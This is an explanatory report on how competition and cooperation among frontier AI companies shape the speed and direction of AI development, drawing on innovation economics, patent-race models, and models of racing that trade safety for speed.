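# How competition and cooperation between AI companies affect the speed and direction of AI development

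## The developers, and what pace and direction mean

A handful of companies build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. They compete for customers, staff, money and technical leadership. They also cooperate by publishing research, agreeing on standards, testing each other's systems and sometimes investing in a rival. Competition and cooperation both affect how fast AI advances, what it becomes good at and how carefully companies work to make it safe.

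Developers build AI models, which are programs that get their abilities from training. During training, computers adjust billions of the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until it performs well on enormous quantities of text, images and code. Training the best models takes so many specialised chips and so much money that few companies can attempt it.

### Who the developers are and what they compete for

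A frontier developer is a company whose most capable models are at or near the best in the world. As of December 2026, the American ones are Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (GPT), Google (Gemini, built by its laboratory Google DeepMind), Meta (Muse Spark) and Elon Musk's xAI (Grok). The main Chinese developers are Alibaba (Qwen), DeepSeek, Moonshot (Kimi), Z.ai (GLM) and MiniMax. The cutoff is a matter of judgement, and a stricter list would keep only the first two or three companies named here. Many of the Chinese companies release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. James (2026) reported in *Chinese Z.ai's latest model tops AI ranking charts* that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 led the rankings of open-weight models in June 2026 and ran on chips from the Chinese maker Huawei.

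These companies compete for customers much as other software companies do. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026 at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens (a token is a fragment of a word), less than it charged for the previous version. It also promised output up to 30% faster (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

They also compete for chips and for researchers, who often move between companies. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, went to Anthropic in 2024 and is now chief scientist of Thinking Machines, a younger American developer. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 in the United States and about 10% in China. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimate that one of China's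 largest data centres has roughly 7% of the capacity of the biggest American one.

The companies compete for capital to buy chips. In the summer of 2026, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* described the AI buildout as the most expensive infrastructure bet in history and said that roughly 40% of the stock market depends on the AI story.

Finally, they compete to be first, because leading helps them compete for everything else. The first company can buy up scarce hardware, data and talent before its rivals do, and can make it costly for customers to switch away. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield made this argument in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), when all three worked at OpenAI.

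### Pace and how to measure it

Pace means how fast the capability of the best AI models rises and how often new ones come out. No single number measures both, so researchers look at test scores, the computing power used for training, and the time between releases.

The research organisation Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one scale called the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The scale is set so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. Epoch AI estimated the rate of progress by fitting straight lines to the scores of models that set a record on release. Ordinary language models improved by 6 points a year between March 2023 and February 2025. In September 2024 OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and the record has since risen by about 14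 points a year. The 20-point gain from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 takes about 17 months at the newer rate and would take more than three years at the older one. The faster progress coincided with a new technique, so a faster pace is not by itself evidence of stronger competition.

At that rate, a one-point gap is equivalent to about 26 days. Bogaart and colleagues reported that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026. This was at the top of the trend's 90% range for that date, which ran from 164 to 174 with a central estimate of about 168. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied that record by 17 November. The two leading companies were therefore about level on the index.

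Behind them the field is more spread out. These are the best scores each developer had reached by mid-August 2026, from the data of Epoch AI:

| Developer | Best model | Release (2026) | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 9 June | 162.5 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 April | 161.7 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3 | 16 July | 157.3 |
| Google | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 13 August | 157.1 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.8 Max | 2 August | 156.4 |
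| xAI | Grok 4.6 | 12 August | 156.2 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 | 13 August | 155.2 |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.2 | 5 August | 155.2 |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.2 | 16 June | 152.0 |
| MiniMax | MiniMax-M3 | 1 June | 147.8 |

Small differences in the table mean little. The top two scores have a margin of error of about three points either way, so the order of Anthropic and OpenAI could easily be reversed. Google has since released Gemini 4, which has also changed its place. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) called one version of Gemini 4 an impressive improvement, though still overrated.

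High benchmark scores can overstate how useful a model is at work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) give several reasons in *We tried to automate Epoch*. Test-makers often calibrate benchmarks against earlier AI rather than people, they favour tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train their models to the test. When the three tried the models of the day on tasks that Epoch AI's own staff do, the best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the requirements. The November models did not reach the standard expected of an employee either. Other measures help a little, such as the "time horizon" from the testing organisation METR, which Epoch AI has also tracked. It is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time.

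Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is an input to development, whereas the ECI measures the capabilities of the resulting model. It matters because Epoch AI has found that exponentially larger inputs can bring large advances in performance. The computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. However, much of that capacity serves existing customers, and developers rarely publish how much compute they used to train their newest model.

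The time between releases is the easiest thing to observe. GPT-4 stayed at the top of the index for 352 days after its release in March 2023, the longest run of any model, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Between September 2024 and June 2026, a new record-holder appeared every 53 days on average. Ten of the thirteen record-holders in that period came from OpenAI, which was mostly surpassing its own models rather than those of other companies. Release dates also depend on when a company decides to sell, since it can hold back a finished model or ship an improvement in two instalments.

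### Direction

Direction means which capabilities, products and kinds of research, including safety research, companies put their effort into. Two companies can move at the same pace in different directions. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, it led Epoch AI's index with 166 points, against 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Epoch AI re-estimates the scale as results come in, so scores from different months are not exactly comparable. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that the model scored a record 170 on mathematics but 164 on software engineering, three points behind Claude Fable 5.1. In late November, Kan and colleagues ranked a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, first overall but still found it poor at software engineering.

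Scores like these measure what a developer achieved, and show only indirectly where it put its people and chips. They also leave out work that raises no score. Anthropic, for example, sells one underlying model under two names. Claude Fable is open to everyone and has strong safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity, while Claude Mythos is available only to organisations that apply for access. The ECI doesn't measure the effort of building those safeguards.

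### Races and ordinary competition

Askell and colleagues define a technological race as a competition to develop a technology in which the largest reward goes to whoever is first. The prize is the extra reward for being first. Most competition is not a race, because in an ordinary market a company that comes second can still do well if its product is better or cheaper.

Much of the AI business looks like any other business. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, judged that Anthropic's record-setting model was not much better for most purposes than the company's Claude Opus 5.5, and kept using Opus for most daily work. Customers like this will not pay much for the very best model. Coming second even has advantages, since a follower can use the leader's research without paying for it and can see more clearly what buyers want and what regulators will permit.

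A race can also be perpetual, with each company trying to stay ahead and none ever winning outright. Companies in such a race are still under pressure to hurry, and the pressure is strongest when the gap between them is small. People disagree about whether the prize in AI is big enough for any of this to apply. Askell and colleagues present their own analysis as one of the more pessimistic scenarios, in which the first mover has at least a moderate advantage.

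The best reason to expect a big prize is automated AI research, in which AI systems design and train better AI systems. The company with the best model would also have the best researcher, in as many copies as its chips could run. Its next model would come sooner, and its lead could widen where it would normally shrink. A head start of a few months, which in an ordinary software market is worth a few months of extra sales, might then decide who leads for years. According to Axios, Anthropic disclosed in June 2026 that Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's code, and warned that AI might be approaching the ability to build its own successors.

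### The prisoner's dilemma

Suppose two developers, A and B, each choose between being careful, which takes more time, and being fast. The table shows invented payoffs for each combination of choices, with A's payoff first.

| | B is careful | B is fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A is fast** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

A does better by being fast whether B is careful (4 rather than 3) or fast (1 rather than 0). The same is true for B, so both choose to be fast and end up with 1, although both could have had 3 by being careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Axios applied the term to the AI companies after 1,171 of their employees wrote in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) that competitive pressure keeps any one company from slowing down alone.

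In this version, trusting B gives A no reason to be careful. If *p* is A's estimate of the probability that B will be careful, being careful brings A 3*p* on average. Being fast brings 4*p* + (1 − *p*), or 3*p* + 1, which is one point more whatever *p* is. But if customers or courts punished careless developers, so that being fast against a careful rival brought only 2, being fast would bring *p* + 1 on average, and A should be careful whenever *p* is above one half. Askell and colleagues derive five routes to cooperation from this comparison: more confidence in the rival, or a change in any of the four payoffs.

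The model is crude, as they admit. Care comes in degrees, companies can be careless without meaning to, and an outsider may be unable to tell accidental carelessness from deliberate carelessness. Real developers also face the choice again with every new AI model, so they can reward a careful rival and retaliate against a careless one. That makes cooperation easier, unless progress becomes so rapid that a single round decides the outcome.

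It is also not always desirable for the companies to escape the dilemma. A price war has the same structure, but customers gain from it, and competition law exists partly to stop companies from agreeing to end one. The case for cooperation is stronger when competition harms the public as well as the companies.

### Forms of cooperation

Companies can cooperate on safety and go on competing over everything else. The forms below run from the loosest to the tightest.

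- Publishing: a company releases a paper, or a model's parameters, and rivals use them. Nobody has to agree to anything.
- Shared standards: companies settle on common ways to test models or report incidents, and each applies them to its own work.
- Joint testing: one company lets another examine its models for dangerous behaviour, which means trusting a competitor with some access.
- Cross-investment: a company owns part of a rival and gains when the rival does well. Google has invested in Anthropic, for instance.
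- Merger: two developers become one. OpenAI promised something close to it in 2018, when it undertook to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-minded project that came near to human-level general AI before OpenAI did.
- Agreed limits on speed: companies bind themselves to advance more slowly than they could. A merger ends the rivalry between two companies and leaves the others free, whereas a limit of this kind works only if every frontier developer keeps to it.

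Does competition make AI advance faster, and does it lead companies to spend too little on safety? Which capabilities and products get more resources because of it, and which get fewer? Do the companies fear each other more than they fear a rival country? Do shared research and testing make AI safer without slowing it? When would a company hold back voluntarily, and would an agreement to slow down be legal? How much can governments change by altering the terms on which the companies compete?

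## Whether competition speeds up innovation

Economists have disagreed for more than eighty years about whether competition speeds up innovation. Evidence from other industries suggests on balance that a second, third or fourth serious rival tends to speed it up, and that further rivals add little. But the measured effects are often small, and in the best-known estimate for computer processors, one of the most closely studied industries, competition slows innovation. In theory, competition can have either effect, depending mostly on how easily rivals can copy an innovation and how much the leading firm already earns without it.

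### Large firms and newcomers

*Market Structure and Innovation* (Loury, 1979) described a conflict between two traditions. Followers of Adam Smith want governments to restrain monopoly and promote competition. Joseph Schumpeter, in *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942), thought temporary monopoly was useful and expected new firms, new inventions and imitators to gradually weaken it.

Schumpeter's case is that a large firm has steadier funds for research projects that may fail, and more sales that can benefit from the results. Gilbert (2006), in *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*, calculates the value of a slightly cheaper production process as the saving per unit times the number of units. A firm that makes a million units a year therefore gains ten times as much from saving one dollar per unit as a firm that makes 100,000. Small firms could make up the difference by licensing the process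 to other firms, but only if they can stop those firms from copying it.

Kenneth Arrow reached the opposite conclusion in 1962, arguing that a monopolist has less reason to innovate than a newcomer. A firm's incentive to innovate is the difference between its profit with the innovation and its profit without it. Suppose a new product would earn its owner 100 in total. A newcomer with no existing sales would gain the full 100. A monopolist already earning 50 from a product that the new one would displace would gain only 50. Economists call this the replacement effect, because the new product replaces profits the monopolist already earns.

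Arrow compared how much a monopolist and a newcomer would each gain from an invention that lowers the cost of making an existing product, assuming that the inventor has a perfect and permanent patent. If the cost falls so far that even a monopolist's price would be below the old cost, both would earn the same profit from the invention. The newcomer gains more because the monopolist gives up the profit it was already earning. If the cost falls by less, the newcomer has to keep its price below the old cost and earns less than the monopolist would. Arrow showed that the newcomer still gains more after subtracting the monopolist's existing profit, provided the newcomer was earning nothing before.

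Arrow's argument is weaker for new products than for cheaper ways of making existing ones. A monopolist can often keep selling the old product beside the new one and charge different customers different prices, so it loses less of its existing profit than Arrow supposed. AI companies routinely do this by selling a cheaper model alongside their best one.

Whether the innovator has a patent matters even more. Gilbert's survey of the theory concludes that competition generally strengthens the incentive to innovate when the innovator can exclude imitators. It generally weakens the incentive when anyone can use the idea, because each additional rival takes some of the sales the innovator hoped would cover its costs. Much of the disagreement between Schumpeter and Arrow arises because they assumed different amounts of copying.

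In 1982, Richard Gilbert and David Newbery explained why a monopolist can also have a reason to hurry. Suppose a monopolist will earn 100 if it alone owns the next product. If a newcomer gets there first, the two will share the market, and price competition will leave them 40 each. The monopolist stands to lose 60 and the newcomer to gain 40, so the monopolist will pay more to win. Arrow's monopolist had less to gain because, unlike this one, it would not lose part of its market to a rival if it did nothing.

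An established firm can pre-empt a newcomer only if innovating first shuts the newcomer out. *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma* (Igami, 2011) examines why established firms innovate more slowly than entrants. It uses records of hard disk makers from 1981 to 1998 to compare two incentives: established firms have less reason to innovate when new products would replace their existing ones, and more reason when innovating could pre-empt rivals. Since established firms were still slower, the incentive to pre-empt had not been enough to close the gap.

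### Patent races

Around 1980, several economists began to model innovation as a race in which the first firm to succeed takes everything. Loury wrote one of the first such papers, and Partha Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz wrote another. Lee and Wilde's *Market Structure and Innovation* (1980) reused Loury's title and most of his model but changed one assumption about costs. The following small example uses Lee and Wilde's version.

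Each lab chooses a yearly success rate *x*. A lab with a rate of 0.2 would wait 1/0.2, or five, years on average to succeed. Maintaining the rate *x* costs 100*x*² a year, so doubling the rate quadruples the cost. The first lab to succeed receives a prize of 100, the others receive nothing, and all labs stop spending. The discount rate is 5% a year, so money is worth about 5% less for each year a lab waits for it.

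Write *a* for the combined success rate of a lab's rivals. The lab's expected profit in today's money is

Π = (100*x* − 100*x*²) / (*a* + *x* + 0.05)

The numerator is what the lab expects to win per year minus what it spends per year. Dividing by the denominator turns this yearly amount into a total. The denominator is large when the race is likely to end soon, because the lab then has only a short time in which it might win and must keep spending.

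To find the best *x*, set the derivative of Π to zero:

(100 − 200*x*)(*a* + *x* + 0.05) = 100*x* − 100*x*²

Dividing both sides by (*a* + *x* + 0.05) leaves Π on the right, so the condition becomes

200*x* = 100 − Π

A lab spends on speed until the cost of going a little faster equals the prize minus the value of its current place in the race. The lab subtracts that value because winning ends the race and it gives up its place. A lone lab's place is valuable because no rival can take the prize. Delay costs it only interest, so it goes slowly. Rivals lower the value of each lab's place, so each lab spends more.

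For a lone lab, *a* is zero and the condition gives *x* = 0.179. With two identical competing labs, *a* equals *x*, so the condition becomes 3*x*² − 0.9*x* − 0.05 = 0 and *x* = 0.348. With three, *a* equals 2*x* and *x* = 0.405. The last row of the table shows two labs that choose their speed together to maximise their joint profit.

| | Success rate of each lab | Expected wait (years) | Yearly spending of each lab | Expected profit of all labs together |
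|---|---|---|---|---|
| One lab | 0.179 | 5.6 | 3.2 | 64 |
| Two rivals | 0.348 | 1.4 | 12.1 | 61 |
| Three rivals | 0.405 | 0.8 | 16.4 | 57 |
| Two labs acting together | 0.135 | 3.7 | 1.8 | 73 |

Adding a rival shortens the expected wait in two ways. Even if neither lab sped up, two labs working at the lone lab's rate would take 2.8 years. Rivalry also makes each lab nearly double its rate, which cuts the wait to 1.4 years. The replacement effect lengthens the wait. If the lone lab already had a product worth 50 that the new one would displace, its net prize would be 50 and its expected wait 8.6 years.

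The two rivals would be better off if both went slower. Racing raises the present value of the prize from 84 to 93, because somebody wins it sooner, but it also raises their total spending from 11 to 32, leaving them 12 worse off together. They overspend because part of what a lab gains by going faster comes at its rival's expense, an effect called business stealing. Suppose both start at the slow joint pace, each expecting a profit of 36.5. If one secretly switches to its most profitable speed, its expected profit rises to 43.4 while the other's falls to 24.9. It gains 6.9 and has no reason to care that its rival loses 11.6. Once both race, each expects 30.4. This is the prisoner's dilemma again, with payoffs calculated from costs and a prize.

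The analysis so far considers only the labs' interests. Customers usually get more out of an innovation than they pay for it, and other researchers learn from it, so the prize is only part of its value to society. If the innovation in the example were worth exactly 100 to society as a whole, the slow joint pace would be best and the race would be wasteful. If it were worth more than about 236, society would do better with the race than with the joint pace, even though the race is worse for both labs. At about 554, the two rivals' speed would be exactly right for society. These figures leave out any danger that speed creates for other people.

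Lee and Wilde's result that each firm speeds up when it has more rivals depends on their assumption that firms pay for research year by year and can stop when a rival wins. In Loury's version, each firm pays for all its research at the start and invests less as the number of firms grows. That money is spent whoever wins, so a lower chance of winning makes the investment less worthwhile. AI companies have both kinds of costs. They commit to data centres years ahead, but they can stop paying for rented chips, electricity and salaries at shorter notice. A company that loses the lead can still use its data centre to serve customers.

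### Leaders, laggards and the inverted U

In all three early models, a firm picks its level of effort only once. Reinganum's 1982 model lets effort vary over time. Real firms also watch each other and react, and models that allow for this give quite different results. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) trace these reactive models to a 1983 paper by Fudenberg and three co-authors and to papers by Christopher Harris and John Vickers in 1985 and 1987.

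Suppose two firms are competing and both know that one is slightly ahead. If the follower spends more, the leader can spend more too and stay ahead. A follower that understands this may drop out, and the leader can then relax. A small lead can therefore end a race, and effort is greatest when the firms are close together. But if the follower can leapfrog the leader with a single discovery, it has a reason to keep trying, and the leader cannot relax.

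*Competition and Innovation* (Aghion, Bloom and colleagues, 2005) gives the best-known account of how competition affects innovation across a whole economy. In its model, every industry has two firms, whose technology is either level or one step apart. Fiercer competition lowers the profits of level firms, so they innovate more to get ahead and escape the competition. But it discourages laggards from innovating, because a laggard that catches up earns only a share of those same reduced profits.

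The overall effect of competition depends on whether most industries have level firms or a leader and a laggard. Where competition is weak, level firms have little incentive to get ahead and laggards catch up quickly, so most industries are level and more competition speeds up innovation. Where competition is strong, firms soon pull ahead and laggards are slow to catch up, so most industries contain a discouraged laggard and more competition slows innovation. As competition increases, innovation therefore rises and then falls, forming an upside-down U.

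In the model, the hump-shaped relationship between competition and innovation is very shallow and depends on how easily laggards can copy leaders. Suppose a leader's profit is half of its industry's sales, and a laggard copies the leader at a rate of 0.3 without any effort. As competition goes from its weakest to its strongest, the innovation rate of each firm that is level with its rival rises from 0.47 to 0.74, while the laggard's own effort falls from 0.38 to 0.24. The industry's total innovation rate rises from 0.785 to a peak of 0.804, then falls to 0.790. If copying is harder, at a rate of 0.1, the hump disappears and more competition only slows innovation.

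Aghion and colleagues tested the idea with data on 311 London-listed firms in 17 industries from 1973 to 1994. They measured innovation by patents, giving more weight to those that later patents cited often. They measured competition by profit margins, reasoning that firms under competitive pressure cannot charge much more than their costs. Innovation peaked in industries with an average margin of about 5%. Their fitted curve implies roughly a third fewer patents at a margin of either 1% or 10%.

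Successful innovation can reduce competition, so someone who simply compares the two might mistake effect for cause. Aghion and colleagues therefore looked at changes in competition caused by government policy: the Thatcher privatisations, the European single market and the interventions of the British competition authority. They found almost the same curve. They also confirmed two other predictions of their model, that technology gaps are wider in more competitive industries and that the hump is steeper where firms are closer together in technology.

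Hashmi (2013), in a paper also called *Competition and Innovation*, repeated the analysis with American manufacturers and did not get the same result. Using exchange rates as the outside source of changes in competition, Hashmi found that innovation fell slightly as competition rose. Hashmi attributes the difference to British firms being closer to their rivals than American ones. That fits the theory, but differences between the two datasets might also explain why the results differ.

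Gelman (2025), in *Reconsidering of "Competition and Innovation"*, reanalyzed the British data with different statistical methods and again found that innovation rises and then falls as competition increases, with a probability above 99%. But this shape is robust only because the method requires all 17 industries to share one curve. Gelman also doubts the measurements, because patents are a rough measure of innovation and profit margins are a rough measure of competition, and the analysis compares the two in the same year although research takes time. The curve is therefore weak evidence about any particular industry. The mechanism behind it, in which close rivals push each other and distant ones give up, is more useful because researchers can check how close the rivals in an industry are.

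### Intel and AMD

Another approach is to study one industry in detail. *Does AMD Spur Intel to Innovate More?* (Goettler and Gordon, 2011) examines processors for personal computers. This industry is convenient to study because two firms, Intel and its smaller rival AMD, made 95% of the processors, and because standard speed tests measure innovation directly, so researchers don't need to count patents.

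Goettler and Gordon built a model in which Intel and AMD set their prices and research spending every quarter, and customers decide whether to upgrade now or wait for something better. After adjusting the model until it reproduced the prices, market shares and rates of improvement from 1993 to 2004, they ran it without AMD.

If Intel had faced no rival, processors would have improved 4.2% faster, but customers would have been worse off by about $12 billion a year because prices would have been 50% higher. Progress would have been faster because processors do not wear out. Intel would have been competing against its own old chips in customers' computers, and it could have persuaded people to replace them only by making much better ones. The high prices would have made each upgrade very profitable.

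Without a competitor, Intel would have spent about $1.7 billion a quarter on research, compared with $0.8 billion for Intel and its competitor combined. Doubling the spending would have produced only 4.2% more progress, because two teams working separately have two chances to succeed.

Nobody has observed a world without AMD, so the estimate is only as reliable as the model, and the model's result depends on market conditions. In the model, two firms innovate faster than one if enough first-time buyers keep arriving, because a single firm can then rely on new customers without having to sell to old ones again. Two firms also innovate faster if buyers care a great deal about quality and little about price.

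Copying also complicates the effect of competition on innovation. In Goettler and Gordon's model, spillovers, which are knowledge that one firm pays to produce and others use free, help the firm that is behind to catch up. When they cut spillovers to 40% of the estimated level, two equally matched firms innovated 11% faster than a monopolist. When they removed spillovers altogether, the firms competed hard for the lead until one fell seven steps behind and gave up, and the leader then slowed down.

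### Hard disk drives

Two firms are only slightly more competitive than one, and most arguments about competition in AI are about whether there should be three, five or ten firms. The hard disk industry went from about a dozen makers to three in twenty years. Igami and Uetake used that history to study how many firms are enough in *Mergers, Innovation, and Entry-Exit Dynamics* (2020).

They had sales and market shares from 1996 to 2016 and a record of who merged, innovated, entered or left. From prices and market shares they worked out each maker's production costs, taking a fall in costs as a sign of innovation. From the makers' decisions they inferred what it cost to innovate, to merge and to enter. With those estimates they simulated the industry under different merger rules. An earlier version of the study, which Igami and Uetake (2019) presented under the same title, gives these totals:

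| Fewest firms that mergers may leave | Average number of firms | Innovations in total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (regulators allow every merger) | 5.80 | 45.5 |
| 2 | 6.12 | 47.8 |
| 3 (close to actual policy) | 6.24 | 48.8 |
| 4 | 6.32 | 49.4 |
| 5 | 6.39 | 49.9 |
| 6 | 6.46 | 50.5 |

Allowing mergers all the way to monopoly would have reduced the number of innovations by about 7%, while insisting on six firms would have increased it by 3.5%. The differences are small partly because regulators can block a merger but cannot stop a weak firm from closing, so merger rules do not change the number of firms much.

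The underlying incentive to innovate varies more, rising steeply from one firm to about four or five and then leveling off. In a summary for the LSE's business blog, Igami and Uetake explain that a strong firm does not care whether its thirteenth competitor survives, and that a weak firm among thirteen expects to leave anyway and sees no point in investing. They also found that under a relaxed merger policy, the hope of a good buyout price attracts entrants and investment early on, but the later loss of competition outweighs this benefit.

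Bennato, Davies and colleagues (2021) point out in *Mergers and innovation* that falling production costs show that firms got better at making disks, but not whether the disks improved. Cost is also an indirect measure, valid only if the model behind it describes the industry correctly. Bennato and colleagues looked instead at what happened after mergers had cut the number of makers from five to three by 2012. Research spending rose. Patenting fell, which they attribute mostly to the end of duplicate and defensive patents. Seagate and Toshiba released more new models and Western Digital fewer. Western Digital may have gained less from its merger because regulators made it keep the business it bought separate for years. These mixed results give no clear sign that going from five firms to three slowed innovation.

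### What carries over to AI

Patent-race models have one prize and one winner. In the AI industry, new models keep taking first place on Epoch AI's index, and companies that lose the lead keep their customers and continue competing. Fudenberg and Koh adapt the older models to AI by replacing the single prize with profits that firms earn continuously, at a rate that rises with a firm's own capability and falls with its rival's. Falling behind then costs a company some income for a while, which is a weaker reason to hurry than the prospect of losing everything.

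The faster firms expect a follower to catch up, the less hard they compete for the lead. Goettler and Gordon estimated the value of leading in the processor market. Being the leader was worth about $75 billion more than being the laggard when firms could learn from each other, and over $300 billion more when they could not, although the immediate difference in profit was similar in both cases.

AI companies learn from each other quickly, through published research, released models and staff who change jobs. In August 2026, Moonshot was about five points behind the best American model, a gap equal to four to five months of progress. Fast copying reduces the reward for each advance, so by Schumpeter's reasoning it should discourage companies from paying for advances. But it also keeps followers close enough for leaders to worry about them. The processor study suggests that a moderate amount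 of copying produces the most innovation. Nobody has measured copying in AI in a way that would show whether the industry has more or less than that amount.

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) considers the extreme case in which every lab publishes its findings about capability immediately. No lab could then get ahead, so the contest for the lead would disappear. Actual releases come late and leave a good deal out, so they weaken the contest without ending it. Where the contest survives, each lab in Gan's model races harder when there are more labs, as in Lee and Wilde's model.

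Very high fixed costs limit the number of labs. If each lab in the worked example had to pay 20 to enter, a third lab would stay out because three rivals would expect to earn only 19 each. The market would settle at two labs even if a regulator preferred three. The example also assumes that a new lab brings its own resources, but chips and AI researchers are scarce, so a new lab takes some of them from existing labs. A tenth developer therefore adds less to the industry's total effort than the example implies, and it may leave the leading labs with smaller training runs.

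As a monopolist, Intel would have to innovate to outdo the chips it had already sold. That pressure is probably weaker in AI, because customers pay for a model as they use it, so a lone AI company could withdraw an old model instead of having to outdo it. The AI market is also growing quickly and many of its buyers are new, and Goettler and Gordon found that two firms innovate faster than one under those conditions. But when they made chips lose quality faster in their model, innovation fell by more with two firms than with one, so their result does not simply reverse for products that aren't durable.

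On balance, rivalry seems to speed up innovation in the AI industry. Several developers are close together, a new technique can put any of them in the lead, and the market is growing. The industry has around ten serious developers, well above the four or five at which hard disk makers' incentive to innovate leveled off, so losing one of the weaker companies would probably have little effect on the pace. Losing one of the two leaders might have a large effect.

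Automated AI research could change this if it let the leading company widen its lead and that company kept its methods secret. That would resemble the processor model without spillovers, where firms spend heavily while the lead is still contested and the loser eventually stops trying. The winner then slows down because it competes only with its own earlier product.

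## Why rivals may spend too little on safety

Patent-race models leave out danger to other people. If hurrying makes an accident more likely, and the accident would hurt rivals and the public as well as the company that caused it, then each company bears only part of the danger its speed creates. It ignores the rest because others bear it. Gan calls this ignored danger the hazard externality.

In theory, competition can lead companies to take risks that all of them would rather avoid, even when everyone is well informed and afraid of a disaster. The size of this effect in AI depends on things nobody has measured, above all how dangerous fast development is and how much a few extra months would improve safety. Experiments and other industries offer some evidence that people give up safety for speed when they compete, but this evidence is much less developed than the theory.

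### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known early model. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a number μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Capability mostly decides the race when μ is large, but when μ is small, a team can overtake almost any rival by dropping its precautions.

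A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards rivals. A team with an enmity of 0 does not mind who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Take two teams that know nobody's capability, not even their own. Both have chosen safety *s*, and one considers lowering it by a small amount ε. Its chance of winning would rise by ε/μ, and each win taken from the rival is worth *se* to it. But half the time it would have won anyway, and in those cases it has only added ε to the chance of a disaster. It stops cutting safety when the gain equals the loss:

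*se*/μ = 1/2, so *s* = μ/(2*e*)

When μ and the teams' hostility, *e*, both equal 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. If the teams were half as hostile, they would choose the maximum safety level.

If each team knows its own capability *x* but not its rival's, it chooses *s* = *x*/(1 + *e*), up to a maximum of 1, so weaker teams are less careful. If both capabilities are public, the leader's safety depends on its lead, Δ. To overtake a leader with safety *s*, the follower would have to be less safe by more than Δ. Winning that way is worth about *s* − Δ to the follower, and letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The two are equal when *s* = Δ/*e*. Above that level the follower would gain by overtaking, so a leader with a close rival has to keep its safety very low to stay ahead.

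The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | μ | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Risk is always lowest when teams know neither their own skill nor their rivals'. A team without this information has to choose one level of safety for every situation, and much of the risk it adds is wasted on races it would have won anyway. A team that knows its position can cut corners only when that helps, either because it is weak or because a rival is close. Compared with knowing only its own skill, knowing its rivals' skill as well raises the risk when enmity is high and skill matters a lot (second row), but lowers it when enmity is lower and skill matters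 less (third row).

More teams usually mean more danger, except when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. In that case, the winner among many teams is probably a strong one, which does not need to cut corners on safety. For example, with an enmity of 0.5 and μ equal to 4, the chance of disaster is 4.7% with two teams and 4.0% with five.

AI companies publish test scores, and the top two companies score about the same. In this model, that combination is bad for safety. But the model assumes a single race with one winner, in which each gain in safety reduces speed by an equal amount. Its result also depends heavily on enmity between the teams. The danger in the model comes from how badly each team wants to win, and teams that did not care who won would take full precautions however many of them there were.

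### Racing at a loss

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed, which makes it more likely to get there first, and safety, which makes a catastrophe less likely but delays AGI. When more firms share the same total resources, they put more of the total into speed and less into safety. AGI then comes sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic when it comes.

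They also found that above a critical market size, firms keep racing even though a firm that achieves AGI is on average worse off than if nobody had. In smaller markets, a firm can expect to gain from achieving AGI.

Competition can lead a firm to build an AGI that it would not build alone, as an example with invented figures shows. Two firms each decide whether to race or stay out. Being first to build a safe AGI is worth 100. Each firm loses 200 in a catastrophe, whether or not it took part, and the chance of a catastrophe is 40% whichever firm builds the AGI. A firm with no rival would be sure to be first, but it would expect 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 200, or −20, so it would not build the AGI. If its rival is racing, however, a firm that stays out expects −80, because the catastrophe would hit it anyway. Joining gives it an even chance of being first, which adds 30 and raises its expectation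 to −50. It would join even if its entry raised the chance of catastrophe to 45%, since it would then expect −62.5, which is still better than −80.

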